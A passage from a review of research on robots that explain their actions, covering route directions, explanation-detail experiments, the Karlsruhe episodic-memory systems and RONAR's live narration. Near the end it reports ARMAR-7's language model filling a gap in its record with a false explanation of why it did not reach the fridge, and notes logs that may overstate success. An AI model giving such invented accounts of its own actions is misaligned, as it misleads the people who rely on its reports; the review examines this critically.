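"Right" here means that the robot described the correct route. Bohus and colleagues had not assessed whether people could follow it, so their advice about detail comes from building and watching the robot. They found that directions for long routes were hard to understand and remember. To shorten them, the robot skipped very short segments, merged others, and stopped after a maximum number of steps with a summary such as "John's office will be in that wing of the building". They also suggested that a robot could start with a summary and then find out which details the listener needed. These ideas are sensible, but CoBot's designers were relying on experience rather than an experimental result.

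Studies that directly compare landmarks with plain turns are hard to find. *FurNav* (2023) describes a robot that can give directions with landmarks or "skeletal" ones such as "go forward, turn left", which roughly match Levels 4 and 3 of CoBot's abstraction. Its preliminary study had seven participants, too few to show which kind works better. In *Lost in the Story* (2025), a robot gave directions as a narrative, and people remembered significantly more individual landmarks and also thought the robot more adaptable. Extra words can evidently help people remember a route, although people who remember more landmarks may not be better at reaching the room.

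Rosenthal, the first author of the CoBot paper, later worked with Carter on *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (2020), which tested about the smallest explanation possible. Sixty people watched a toy-sized robot drive across three maps, each about a metre on each side, while they played Snake, a computer game they could not pause. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a particular type of square. The experimenter told everyone which squares to watch for, and also told half of them that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those squares. On the map of outer space, this explanation added eight words to the instructions.

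Rosenthal and Carter counted key presses and lost games in the 20 seconds around each point where the robot might make an error. On the first two maps, people who had received the explanation concentrated more on the game. By the third map the effect had disappeared, presumably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. The questionnaires showed neither this change nor a difference in trust between robots that entered the forbidden squares and robots that did not, although people played more slowly when the robot made an error.

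Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter (2022), in *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, came closer to testing the amount and kind of detail. They gave each participant one of several types of route explanation, then measured how well participants predicted the robot's path and how they divided their attention between the robot and a dot-tracking task. The explanations affected how well people predicted the path. People could pay the least attention to the robot when the explanation was concise and required no mental transformation, such as working out which way "left" is for a robot that is facing you.

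In CoBot's terms, conciseness is a matter of specificity, while mental transformation has more to do with abstraction. An account in Level 1 coordinates can be very brief and still leave a visitor with a lot to work out. The experiment therefore supports giving short accounts in familiar terms to people who are busy with something else, but it doesn't show that such accounts would suit someone who wants to know why a parcel was late.

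### A long message that didn't help

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports that the longest message was the least useful. In the study, 202 participants from Mechanical Turk each went on three simulated missions with a robot scout, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant starting the search again.

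Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. All of them used a partially observable MDP, a version of the MDP in which the program cannot see the true state and has to estimate it from imperfect sensors. Templates turned parts of this model into messages. Participants with a faulty robot got these results (the word counts are for sample messages in the paper):

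| Message | Words | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Trust (1–7) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 12 | 52.2% | 71.9% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Verdict, chemical sensor and camera | 61 | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Verdict, chemical sensor, camera and microphone | 46 | 93.7% | 87.0% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Verdict and confidence | 19 | 97.0% | 91.9% | 6.15 | 5.51 |

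The 61-word message did no better than the verdict alone (the drop from 52.2% to 43.0% was not significant). If the camera is unreliable, a report that it has seen no gunmen doesn't help anyone decide whether to wear the gear. A microphone can pick up a suspicious conversation that contradicts the camera. Participants can also tell from a low confidence figure that the assessment may be wrong, and giving the figure took only one extra sentence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

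None of the messages made a significant difference when the robot was always right. People had no need to question its verdicts and may not have read the explanations closely.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the two successful messages in a second round, after the two-sensor message had failed, and left out the advice about protective gear that had made the earlier message longer. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If the least patient people dropped out, those who remained in the explanation groups may have been unusually diligent. But neither problem seems likely to account for a rise from 43% to more than 90%.

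The self-ratings in the last column of the table may not reflect actual understanding. People who received the confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage contains no information about its sensors or reasoning. Wang and colleagues found this concerning because these participants could not have worked out that the camera was at fault. Participants also felt they understood the perfect robot better than the faulty one (5.98 compared with 4.70, averaged over all the messages), so their ratings may partly have reflected how well the missions were going.

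Relevance may also explain why people did better with Boggess and colleagues' improved logical statements. However, those statements were often shorter too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of relevance from that of length.

### More reasons, or more detail about each reason

An explanation can be more detailed because it covers more of a system or because it describes each part more precisely. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the two separately. They called the first "completeness", how much of the system an explanation describes, and the second "soundness", how truthful each part of the explanation is. Soundness is close to what this field calls faithfulness.

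Their system recommended music in two steps. It found listeners with similar tastes to choose the artists, and then 100 decision trees voted on which songs to play. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, heard up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the system had chosen it. There were four groups:

| Group | People | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Chart of the whole process |
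|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | One feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, including the best, 8.4, while most of the group with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance.

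Completeness seems to have helped more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups correctly named an average of 5.5 song features that the system used, compared with 4.3 for everyone else, and made fewer mistakes about features. High soundness with low completeness produced some of the worst scores. People who saw the four trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others.

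Oversimplifying also had drawbacks. The group that saw only one feature had the three lowest trust scores, and one member couldn't understand why the explanation kept returning to loudness. Yet this group was also the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort.

These results are suggestive at best, since the study was qualitative and each group had only four or five people. The scoring also somewhat favoured completeness, because people find it easier to describe parts of a system they have been told about. The fuller explanations also contained different kinds of information, not just more of it. The chart of the whole process seems to have been especially useful. Few people referred to it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation.

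People did not always use the information they had. All 17 people received a complete list of the features the system considered, but every one of them at some point credited it with using something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

### Brief reasons for experts

Helen Hastie's group at Heriot-Watt University ran a similar comparison on underwater vehicles. Their chat assistant, MIRIAM, answered operators' questions about missions they could not observe directly. To build its explanations, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, asked an expert to watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing. They turned the expert's account into a tree of possible reasons, and templates turned the reasons into sentences. (Their customers, who included the military, preferred templates because the wording was predictable.)

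If an operator asked why a vehicle was spiralling up, the assistant could say briefly that it "is doing a GPS fix", or add that it was doing this at the start of a survey to improve data quality. When the assistant was not certain of the reason, it could list several possible reasons or give only the most likely one.

The participants were 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, divided into three groups of seven. They watched three videos in which an operator questioned the assistant, and then rated the explanations:

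| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Giving several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either alternative on the two questions about understanding. The other differences were not significant. Giving only one reason came last on every measure, possibly because the most likely reason in the second video changed as more data arrived. People who had seen only one reason felt that the assistant had changed its mind, whereas those who had seen the full list could see that the new answer had already been a possibility.

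This disadvantage may not last, since by the third video the group that received one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that a single reason might be appropriate when there is less urgency.

All the understanding scores are self-ratings, and Wang's participants showed how misleading those can be. The averages also combine three ratings from each person. If the statistical tests treated these ratings as coming from 21 separate people per group, they overstated the certainty of the results. In a later paper from the same research group, *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) wrote that the explanations had "marginally improved" operators' understanding.

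*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) studied explanations with history as the added detail. People recruited online watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. Under some conditions, explanations that included history could increase trust and confidence and help people keep an accurate understanding of the robot's behaviour. The effect on accuracy is the more encouraging result, because greater trust is not obviously a benefit when the robot has just failed.

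### People don't always choose what works

The clearest comparison of preference with performance comes from *Automatic Verbal Depiction of a Brick Assembly for a Robot Instructing Humans* (Younes, Bailly and colleagues, 2022). Only the robot had the design of the finished model, and a person had to place toy bricks according to its instructions.

The researchers and ten volunteers wrote instructions in French for 24 scenes. Fifteen other people then chose the best instruction for each scene. They had been told to prefer compact wording, but they picked the shortest option only 58% of the time. They also tended to avoid instructions with an extra check that the brick was in the right place, choosing these only 25% of the time.

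Forty more people then placed bricks in an online simulation, following the best and worst human instructions from the earlier stage and two kinds that a program generated. One kind referred to existing structures, as in an instruction to make a bridge by placing a blue bar across the top of the staircase and the north tower. The other described the same position by lining the bar up with the previous cube and leaving two studs free. The two kinds differ much as Level 4 and Level 2 of CoBot's abstraction do, although mentioning the bridge also gives the purpose of the step.

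According to the paper's abstract, referring to completed parts of the model improved performance, but the detailed results are more mixed. In scenes with only one structure, people were significantly faster with the best human instructions than with any of the others, but Younes and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two generated kinds. In the few scenes with more than two structures, people placed bricks correctly most often, by a large margin, when the generated instructions did not mention structures.

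Participants nevertheless said they preferred instructions that referred to structures (average agreement 3.98 out of 5). This preference makes sense when there is only one tower on the board. But with several structures, the person has to find the right ones and work out how the new brick relates to them, whereas the last brick placed is easy to find. Younes and colleagues conclude that researchers should use preferences to choose promising wordings, then test how well people perform with them.

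*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) also found that people's preferences did not match their performance. It studied explanations of the data behind an AI system and did not involve a robot. It compared summaries with detailed explanations, each presented either all at once or in stages. People liked the summaries because they found them comfortable. Detailed explanations presented all at once did not consistently help people write better critiques. When the details came in stages, people took in significantly more content than the summary groups did and reported about the same mental effort.

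This supports the suggestion by Bohus and colleagues that a robot should begin with a summary and add detail as needed. CoBot's dialogue system allowed something similar, but its classifier often misclassified users' requests. A "more detail" button would avoid this problem, at least on a screen.

### Task, expertise or measurement?

Kulesza's participants did best with the fullest explanations, while the underwater-vehicle experts rated brief reasons higher. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. Before the study, their participants had rated their own knowledge of how the vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7, so they probably didn't need to be told why a vehicle surfaces for a GPS fix. Elizalde's training program for power-station operators was based on the same assumption and gave novices more background.

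Expertise is a plausible explanation, but there are at least two others. The studies measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues scored what people said about the system, while the Heriot-Watt group asked people to rate how much the explanations had helped. The studies also meant different things by soundness. Leaving out the reference to data quality doesn't make "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" any less true, whereas reducing 100 decision trees to a remark about loudness makes the explanation less accurate. The results would be compatible even if the participants in both studies had been equally expert, because people can benefit from shorter sentences and still be misled by false simplifications.

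In both studies, detailed explanations that left out reasons were among the least successful. Wang and colleagues similarly found that two sensor reports were of little use without a third. But their result also shows that completeness isn't always necessary, because a confidence figure without any sensor readings worked as well as all three reports.

That finding seems to conflict with Kulesza's, because only two of the 17 music listeners mentioned the confidence figure, each only once. The difference is probably due to the task. Wang's participants had to decide whether to rely on a verdict, and a percentage is ideal for that, whereas the music listeners had to explain how a recommendation came about, which a percentage doesn't show. Task also helps to explain the mixed results for landmarks. A story can make landmarks easier to remember, but someone placing a brick needs to identify one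 position among several and can then forget it.

The evidence that the right amount of detail depends on expertise is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the task or the measurement, because none of these experiments gave experts and novices the same explanations and then tested what each group could do with them. CoBot's designers guessed that researchers would want every detail and other people only a general picture. They may well be right about what people would ask for, but the music listeners were novices, and those who received the most detail understood the system best.

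## The Karlsruhe household robots: from templates to a searchable memory

Tamim Asfour's group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has worked on robot narration since 2017. Its humanoid robots do household jobs, and an account of housework can vary in detail even more than an account of a route. Preparing a salad, for example, can be described as one task, as perhaps a dozen actions, or as thousands of small hand movements. At first, the listener's settings determined how much of this detail the robot described. Later, the group trained a neural network on examples, and then let a language model search the robot's records for the information needed to answer a question.

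Zhu and colleagues built the 2017 system with Veloso's group for a wheeled humanoid called ARMAR-III. Its narration program started from an *episodic memory*, a searchable, time-stamped record of what the robot perceived and did, whereas CoBot's had started from a route plan.

### Turning sensor data into log entries

Zhu and colleagues divide the robot's experience into three layers:

- A *task* is a whole activity, such as moving an object from one place to another. The program infers it from a sequence of movements.
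- An *action* is one step of the robot's plan, such as grasping, pouring or wiping. It has a name and a list of parameters, including the hand, the place and the object.
- A *primitive action* is something the program can detect directly in the sensor data, such as a straight stretch of driving, a short hand movement, a grasp or a release.

State machines write the log's entries for actions and primitive actions. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few states and switches to another when a particular event occurs. The one for driving is idle until the path planner sets a target, and it writes an entry with positions and times whenever the target changes. While a hand is moving, another state machine samples the hand's position and writes an entry for each new point.

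When the finger joints bend by more than a threshold, the program records a grasp if the hand is closing and a release if it is opening. One entry records that the robot grasped a box of Vitalis cereal on 28 March 2017 at 23:24:48.

This rule assumes that a closing hand has caught something, so the log would presumably still contain a grasp if the hand closed beside the cereal box. The log also has no field for success or failure, although the state machine for driving has a failure state.

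### From coordinates to landmarks

Positions in the log are coordinates in millimetres. To put them into words, the program uses a map of fixed furniture and appliances, a map of hand-labelled spots such as the centre of the table, and a map of movable objects that it updates over time. It replaces a position with the nearest landmark, provided that the landmark is close enough. In one example the robot starts a drive at (3409.55, 7100.15), and the sideboard is at (3400, 7000). The distance between them is

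$$\sqrt{9.55^2+100.15^2}\approx 101\text{ mm}$$

so the robot started "near sideboard".

For the direction of a hand movement, the program compares angles. If $\mathbf m$ is the vector from the start of the movement to its end, and $\mathbf l$ is the vector from the start to a landmark, the angle between them is

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\mathbf m\cdot\mathbf l}{|\mathbf m||\mathbf l|}$$

The program picks the landmark with the smallest angle as the one that the hand was moving towards. It ignores height.

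The results can be misleading. In one sample account, the robot moves its right hand from the centre of the table to a corner, "for a total of 44.345375 mm", but those two spots are 800 mm apart on the published map. Each label may be the best match available, but together they describe a movement the hand did not make. The same account gives the robot's rotation during the drive from the sideboard as 223.412857 degrees, which is exactly the final heading minus the initial one. The robot could have reached the same heading by turning about 137 degrees the other way, and the account doesn't show which way it turned.

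### Hand movements or a green cup

Zhu and colleagues kept CoBot's abstraction and specificity but replaced locality with a "semantic level". The robot describes its tasks and planned actions at levels 1 and 2, and its primitive actions at level 3. The program now selects part of the experience in a separate step, filtering the log by the time and objects the user asks about. Filtering by time suits a kitchen robot, which may do many different things at the same counter in a week.

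The paper calls its three dimensions orthogonal, as the CoBot paper did, but abstraction and specificity affect the output only at semantic level 3. There, abstraction determines whether the robot gives coordinates, landmarks, or a rough area or direction such as "leftwards". At the lowest specificity the robot gives only the time taken, and at higher levels it adds distances, speeds and angles.

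Two sample accounts show how much the semantic level matters. At level 3, with medium abstraction and specificity, the robot lists one hand movement after another, with distances to the nearest nanometre. Zhu and colleagues call this account "natural and detailed". At level 2, the robot describes a whole errand in four steps, one of which is "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand." The second account is much more useful, except perhaps to someone debugging an arm.

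The planner already had an action for grasping, with blanks for the cup, the sink and the hand, and the program used a template to turn these into English rather than condensing the hand movements. The account is readable because people had designed the planner around concepts like "grasp". It may also overstate the robot's success, because the program begins an entry when the robot starts a step of its plan, and the entry doesn't record whether the step worked.

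Zhu and colleagues couldn't have found this problem in their evaluation because their simulation excluded failures in movement and perception, even though their paper gives unfinished tasks and mistakes as reasons people would want an account. No human judges took part either. As with CoBot, the evaluation mainly showed that higher specificity produces more words.

### Training a network on examples

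Four years later, the Karlsruhe group tried to do without templates. In *Deep Episodic Memory for Verbalization of Robot Experience*, Bärmann, Peller-Konrad and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,011 simulated kitchen episodes and on questions and answers that a program generated from them. This time the data included failed actions.

The network compresses each recorded moment into a list of numbers. When someone asks a question, T5, a small pretrained language model, combines the question with these lists and writes an answer. The network has to create the lists before it receives the question, which makes the problem harder than answering a question about a video that is still available. People also can't read the lists, so they can't check an answer against them as they could against Zhu's log.

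The network answered 54% of questions correctly when its memory held one episode, 27% with five and 23% with ten. A version with no access to the memory scored about 20% by guessing, so the memory helped very little at ten episodes. In 59% of its answers, the guessing version reported a failed attempt to move the same juice and red cup to the countertop. On questions that people wrote themselves, the network answered 7 of 50 correctly, and nearly half of its answers had nothing to do with the question.

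*A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains how the group connected this network to its robots. When the speech recogniser stores a new sentence in the robot's memory, a program passes it to the network and stores the reply in the same memory.

In *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, DeChant and Bauer (2022) at Columbia University trained models to summarise what a simulated robot had done. In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained a single model to summarise the robot's actions and answer questions about them from video frames. The prompt "summarize what you did" produces one sentence, such as "throw out a chilled piece of apple". The prompt "narrate what you did" produces a list of steps, such as picking up a knife, slicing the apple and cooling it in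 the fridge.

The model learned these two levels of detail from its training data. People had written the short summaries of each episode, and a program had produced the long ones by converting plans to English. The data included no summaries of intermediate detail, but a user could instead ask a follow-up question, such as what the robot did just before it went to the bin.

The model's long summaries matched the correct version exactly 85% of the time in rooms it had seen in training and 47.5% of the time in new rooms, where 94.5% of the individual words were still right. The model often confused small objects. In one episode it mistook a book for a pen in its answer to a question, its short summary and its long summary, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

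DeChant and colleagues also left five objects out of the training summaries but kept them in the training questions. The model then produced correct long summaries involving those objects 52% of the time in familiar rooms, compared with 0% when the questions omitted them too. The improvement came from questions about what happened just before or after an action, while questions about whether an object was present made almost no difference.

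### A tree that a language model can search

The Karlsruhe and Columbia researchers then worked together on a system called H-EMV, which they released in 2024. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization Using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, organise the robot's memory as a tree, with raw data at the bottom and increasingly general summaries above it:

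| Level | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Images, sound, joint positions, current action and goal | Sensors and controller |
| 1 | Objects and their relations, such as "on top" | Object recognition |
| 2 | Events, which begin when the scene, the action or the goal changes or someone speaks | Template |
| 3 | Goals, each covering one or more events | Template |
| 4 and above | Summaries of the level below | Language model |

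A language model builds the upper levels. Given a list of neighbouring entries, it groups those that belong together and summarizes each group, then does the same with the summaries until only one remains. Templates still generate the text at levels 2 and 3, so the language model starts from sentences much like those of 2017.

When someone asks a question, a language model starts with a closed tree, in which it can see the times and summaries of the top entries but nothing below them. It writes short commands to open an entry, close it again, search by meaning or have a second model examine an image. One example, adapted from a recording of the group's newer robot ARMAR-7, concerns the colour of the milk packaging that the robot grasped "yesterday around 3 PM":

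1. The language model works out that yesterday was 28 May 2024 and opens that day.
2. It closes everything except an entry for 14:10 to 15:42 and searches this for "grasp milk".
3. It opens the resulting entry for 14:55 to 14:56, which contains two recorded moments.
4. None of the summaries mentions the colour, so it has the second model look at the image from 14:56:01. The answer is green and white.

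With Zhu's system, the robot could have given the colour only if somebody had included it in the map of objects. H-EMV can find details nobody has put into words, as long as the image still exists.

### Accuracy and cost

Bärmann and colleagues tested H-EMV on episodes from TEACh, a collection of simulated household tasks. They joined up to 100 episodes, each about six minutes long, and gave them dates spread over as much as two months. For comparison, they gave another language model the whole record at once. The cost is in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process:

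| Episodes | Correct, H-EMV | Tokens per question, H-EMV | Correct, whole record | Tokens per question, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4,800 | 32% | 120,000 |
| 25 | 45% | 4,700 | 35% | 422,000 |
| 100 | 32% | 5,000 | 3% | 1,893,000 |

H-EMV used GPT-4o and the system it was compared with used Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the models. The difference in cost is too large to be explained by the choice of model.

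These figures also depend on perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the correct objects and actions. When H-EMV worked from images alone, it answered only 12% of questions correctly for five episodes, while Gemini, given the images directly, answered 24% or more. Gemini's advantage disappeared as the histories grew longer. If H-EMV misidentifies an object at the bottom of the tree, the error can carry into every summary above it.

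H-EMV answered 40 questions about hours of first-person video, mostly of tourists, and got 28% right and another 25% partly right. On questions about recordings of ARMAR-7, it got 43% right and 27% partly right. Giving Gemini the whole ARMAR-7 record produced nearly as many correct answers (40%) but fewer partly correct ones (10%), and used 18 times as many tokens.

A later test raises doubts about the summaries. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 method, which searches a tree of summaries, with one that searches a plain list of goals without summaries. In the 2024 tests, removing the summaries had made the answers much worse. On new questions about histories of 25 episodes, however, the plain list produced 71% correct answers and the tree 32%. The tree needed fewer tokens per question, about 21,000 compared with 37,000, but summaries leave things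 out, and a language model may then fail to open the entry that contains the answer. The group regards such failures as a major source of errors. It argues that a plain list would become too expensive and eventually too long for a language model. That is plausible for a robot that runs for months, but 25 episodes were not enough to reach that point.

### Templates again, with a language model to match questions

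In 2025 Plewnia and Asfour, members of the same group, went back to templates. *Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences* uses a language model to match a question to a known type and extract its details. Ordinary code then finds the answer and puts it into a sentence. If someone asks what was in the dishwasher the last time the robot opened it, the program searches backwards through the robot's actions until it finds one that opened the dishwasher. It then looks up which objects the robot saw there at about that time and lists them.

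If a question fits no known type, a larger language model writes a new definition, including the code for the search. Across 17 types of question about ARMAR-7's work, these definitions led to correct answers 53% of the time. They failed completely on the four most complex types, such as questions about what the robot did before or after some action. Accuracy rose to 89% when an expert, who was one of the researchers, corrected the definitions or wrote new ones where the model had failed.

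Plewnia and Asfour also compared their program with H-EMV on 12 types of question:

| | H-EMV | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 5, plus 2 partly correct | 4 at first, 9 after small corrections |
| Tokens per question | 48,200 | 418 |
| Average time per question | 14.8 s | 4.8 s |

Without the expert, the templates were no more accurate than the tree. They cost less and are more consistent, because a correct definition keeps working and doesn't add invented details. They were also better at counting and at recalling things that had little to do with the robot's task, such as overheard speech. H-EMV did well on questions about details central to an action, such as which object the robot had grasped. Terra and colleagues' program has a similar division of labour.

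### Learning what to forget

H-EMV's memory grows for as long as the robot runs, and the original version built the tree only after the events were over. The system in *Learning to Forget* updates the tree while the robot works and deletes entries that have expired. At the lower levels of the tree, an entry for events that ended at time $t_{\text{end}}$ first expires at

$$\tau=t_{\text{end}}+\Delta t$$

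where $\Delta t$ is 15 minutes for raw observations and a day for goals, for example. A language model then gives the expired entry a relevance score $\alpha$, which extends its life by $\alpha\,\Delta t$. A goal with a score of 3 therefore lasts four days instead of one, and a score of 0 means deletion.

The language model bases the score on rules learned from users. If someone asks about an event the robot has forgotten and says it was important, the model writes a new rule, for example that the robot should always remember seeing valuable items like keys. People can read and correct the rules.

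The tests had two rounds. The robot first had to answer a question about details that had already expired, and then received feedback that it should always remember such things. Later it had to answer a question about a similar event:

| Recordings | System | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | At least partly correct, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 5 episodes | With forgetting | 20% | 34% | 48% |
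| Simulated, 5 episodes | Without forgetting | 48% | 28% | 46% |
| Simulated, 5 episodes | 2024 method | 58% | 44% | 64% |
| ARMAR-7 | With forgetting | 12% | 20% | 48% |
| ARMAR-7 | Without forgetting | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| ARMAR-7 | 2024 method | 32% | 44% | 52% |

Feedback clearly helped. But according to the paper's abstract, the system also maintains accuracy while reducing memory by 45% and computation at question time by 35%. Those savings match the comparison with the 2024 method on the short simulated histories, where accuracy fell from 51% of all questions with the 2024 method to 27% with the new system. The claim is more reasonable for the second round, when the system is compared with the same live-built tree without forgetting. Even that round favoured the new system, since every question was about something the user had just told the robot to remember.

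Total token use also rose. On the short histories, deciding what to forget took about 153,000 tokens per history, while answering a question took 9,400. The robot can do most of this work at night, so users don't have to wait for it. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, separately measures the resources needed to build a memory and to use it, which makes this trade-off easier to see. The program in *Learning to Live* (2026) also does most of its processing in advance. It turns a day of video from an office robot into a memory with 1,296 images, and answers every later question without going through the video again. Its descriptions keep references to the original frames, so users can check answers against them.

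ARMAR-7 ran the forgetting system for several weeks. The tree was usually less than two minutes behind events, though the longest delay was 7.2 minutes. One conversation from this period shows that the system is still far from explaining failures. A user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, it replied that it had not tried to. The user then asked both questions in one sentence, and the robot said that it had stopped because the navigation was aborted, for a reason that was not in its history.

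The last answer is the honest one; the language model had earlier filled a gap in the record with a false explanation. Because the memory search starts afresh for each question, nothing prevents one answer from contradicting another. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a basic account of what a robot did is in some ways a prerequisite for understanding why it did it. The fridge conversation supports this, but it also shows that a better search cannot recover a reason missing from the record.

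### Settings, examples or search?

Zhu's settings make the level of detail predictable, but users have to know that the settings exist. DeChant's model needs only an ordinary request, but it offers only the two levels of detail in its training data. With H-EMV, the level of detail depends on the question. A question about the colour of a milk carton leads the search down to a single image, while a question about what happened last week may need only the upper summaries. This works well for people who know what they want to find out, but less well for someone who asks "What did you do today?", because the language model has to guess how long an answer they would like.

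The newer template system has no such flexibility. Plewnia and Asfour acknowledge that, unlike the CoBot and ARMAR-III systems, theirs doesn't adapt its accounts to the listener. In an extension that reports where the robot last saw someone, the available data determine the detail. Plewnia and Asfour, in *Who Was Where*, give the room and a nearby piece of furniture if the robot has both, and otherwise just the room. Of 40 answers, 19 gave both correctly and 18 gave the correct room alone. A listener who needs only the room still hears about the fridge. (Such a memory also tracks people's movements, and the paper leaves privacy to future work. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues more generally that these memories could help people monitor AI agents but would also create new risks.)

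None of these evaluations tested whether people got the amount of detail they wanted. The Karlsruhe researchers have a category for correct answers with too much information, but they judge this against a reference answer rather than asking a listener. Their tree would suit such a test well because it stores accounts of the same events at several levels of detail, which a robot could present in stages.

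## Language models that narrate a robot's sensor data

RONAR, from the University of Washington, uses a language model to comment on a robot's work as it happens, whereas the Karlsruhe robots mostly answer questions about the past. The 2024 paper on RONAR, *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, presents the system's lack of templates as an advantage. However, people still had to describe each part of the robot and name the steps of each task, so some of the vocabulary is hand-written.

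### Picking the moments to narrate

RONAR was tested on Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, doing four household jobs such as putting a dirty cup in the sink. The cameras, joints and planner produce data at different rates, so RONAR first combines it into frames 0.2 seconds apart. An average run has about 1,018 frames, too many to narrate, so RONAR keeps only the "key events".

It finds them with two measurements. Optical flow is the amount by which the camera image shifts between frames, and the joint and wheel sensors record how far the robot itself has moved. RONAR standardizes both, much as WHY did with its Advisors' scores, ignores values below average and adds up the rest. Frame $i$ becomes a key event when the total since the last one, at frame $c$, passes a threshold:

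$$\sum_{k=c}^{i}\sum_{a}\left(\tilde\lambda_k^{a}+\tilde x_k^{a}\right)>80$$

Here $\tilde\lambda$ is the standardized flow, $\tilde x$ is the standardized movement, and $a$ runs over four kinds of motion (driving, turning, moving the camera and moving the arm). A change in the planner's step also counts as a key event.

To test this method, the designers checked how often a key event fell within 1.5 seconds of a failure that an expert had marked:

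| Source of key events | Key events per run | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 12 | 57% |
| All sources, threshold 80 | 30 | 62% |
| All sources, threshold 5 | 251 | 74% |

The planner's changes of step catch about 57% of failures. In a run of about 204 seconds, 12 evenly spaced events would catch only about 18%. Changes of step probably do better because a failure often ends a step. At the threshold of 80, the flow and movement data more than double the number of narrations but catch only another 5% of failures. The remaining 38% have no key event near them. RONAR writes nothing when such a failure happens, though a later narration may mention it.

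### Three summaries and a running account

For each key event, RONAR prepares three summaries. The environment summary uses an object detector and a depth camera to list nearby objects with their distances and relative positions. For the internal summary, a language model pairs each sensor reading with a plain-English version. For example, it pairs a wrist extension at 19.23% of its maximum with "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." The planning summary gives the task, its steps, the current step and the results of earlier steps, so that a narration can connect a failure with an earlier problem.

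The language model then writes the narration $n_t$ from the new summaries $s_t$, all the previous narrations $N_{t-1}$ and the mode $m$ that the user has chosen:

$$n_t=\mathrm{LLM}(N_{t-1},s_t\mid m)$$

Including previous narrations in the input helps the model avoid repeating itself and makes the text flow, but any mistake in one narration becomes part of the input for the next.

Some mistakes are already in the model's input. The paper's sample environment summary places the sofa and the coffee table each to the left of the other, and the stool and the coffee table each to the right of the other. A language model can write an equally smooth sentence from either of two contradictory statements.

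### Three presets instead of 36 settings

Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, a dissertation by one of RONAR's designers, includes narrations of a single moment in all three modes. In CoBot's terms, the modes work like this:

| Mode | Abstraction | Specificity | Locality | Length of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Plain words | One statement | Whatever needs the user's attention | 22 words |
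| Info | Plain words, with no numbers or technical part names | Several sentences | Surroundings, robot and plan at that moment | 85 words |
| Debug | Numbers and names such as "joint_lift" | All details | Same as Info | About 200 words |

RONAR gives users three presets instead of CoBot's 36 combinations. The presets are much easier to understand, which matters because some CoBot users confused a shorter account with one that covered less of the route. RONAR's alert mode also selects what to report by importance, which CoBot could not do.

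Users can no longer set abstraction and specificity separately. Only the longest account includes numbers, so a user can't get a brief, precise one like CoBot's single sentence giving the distance and time on one floor. There is also no mode that covers every detail in plain words.

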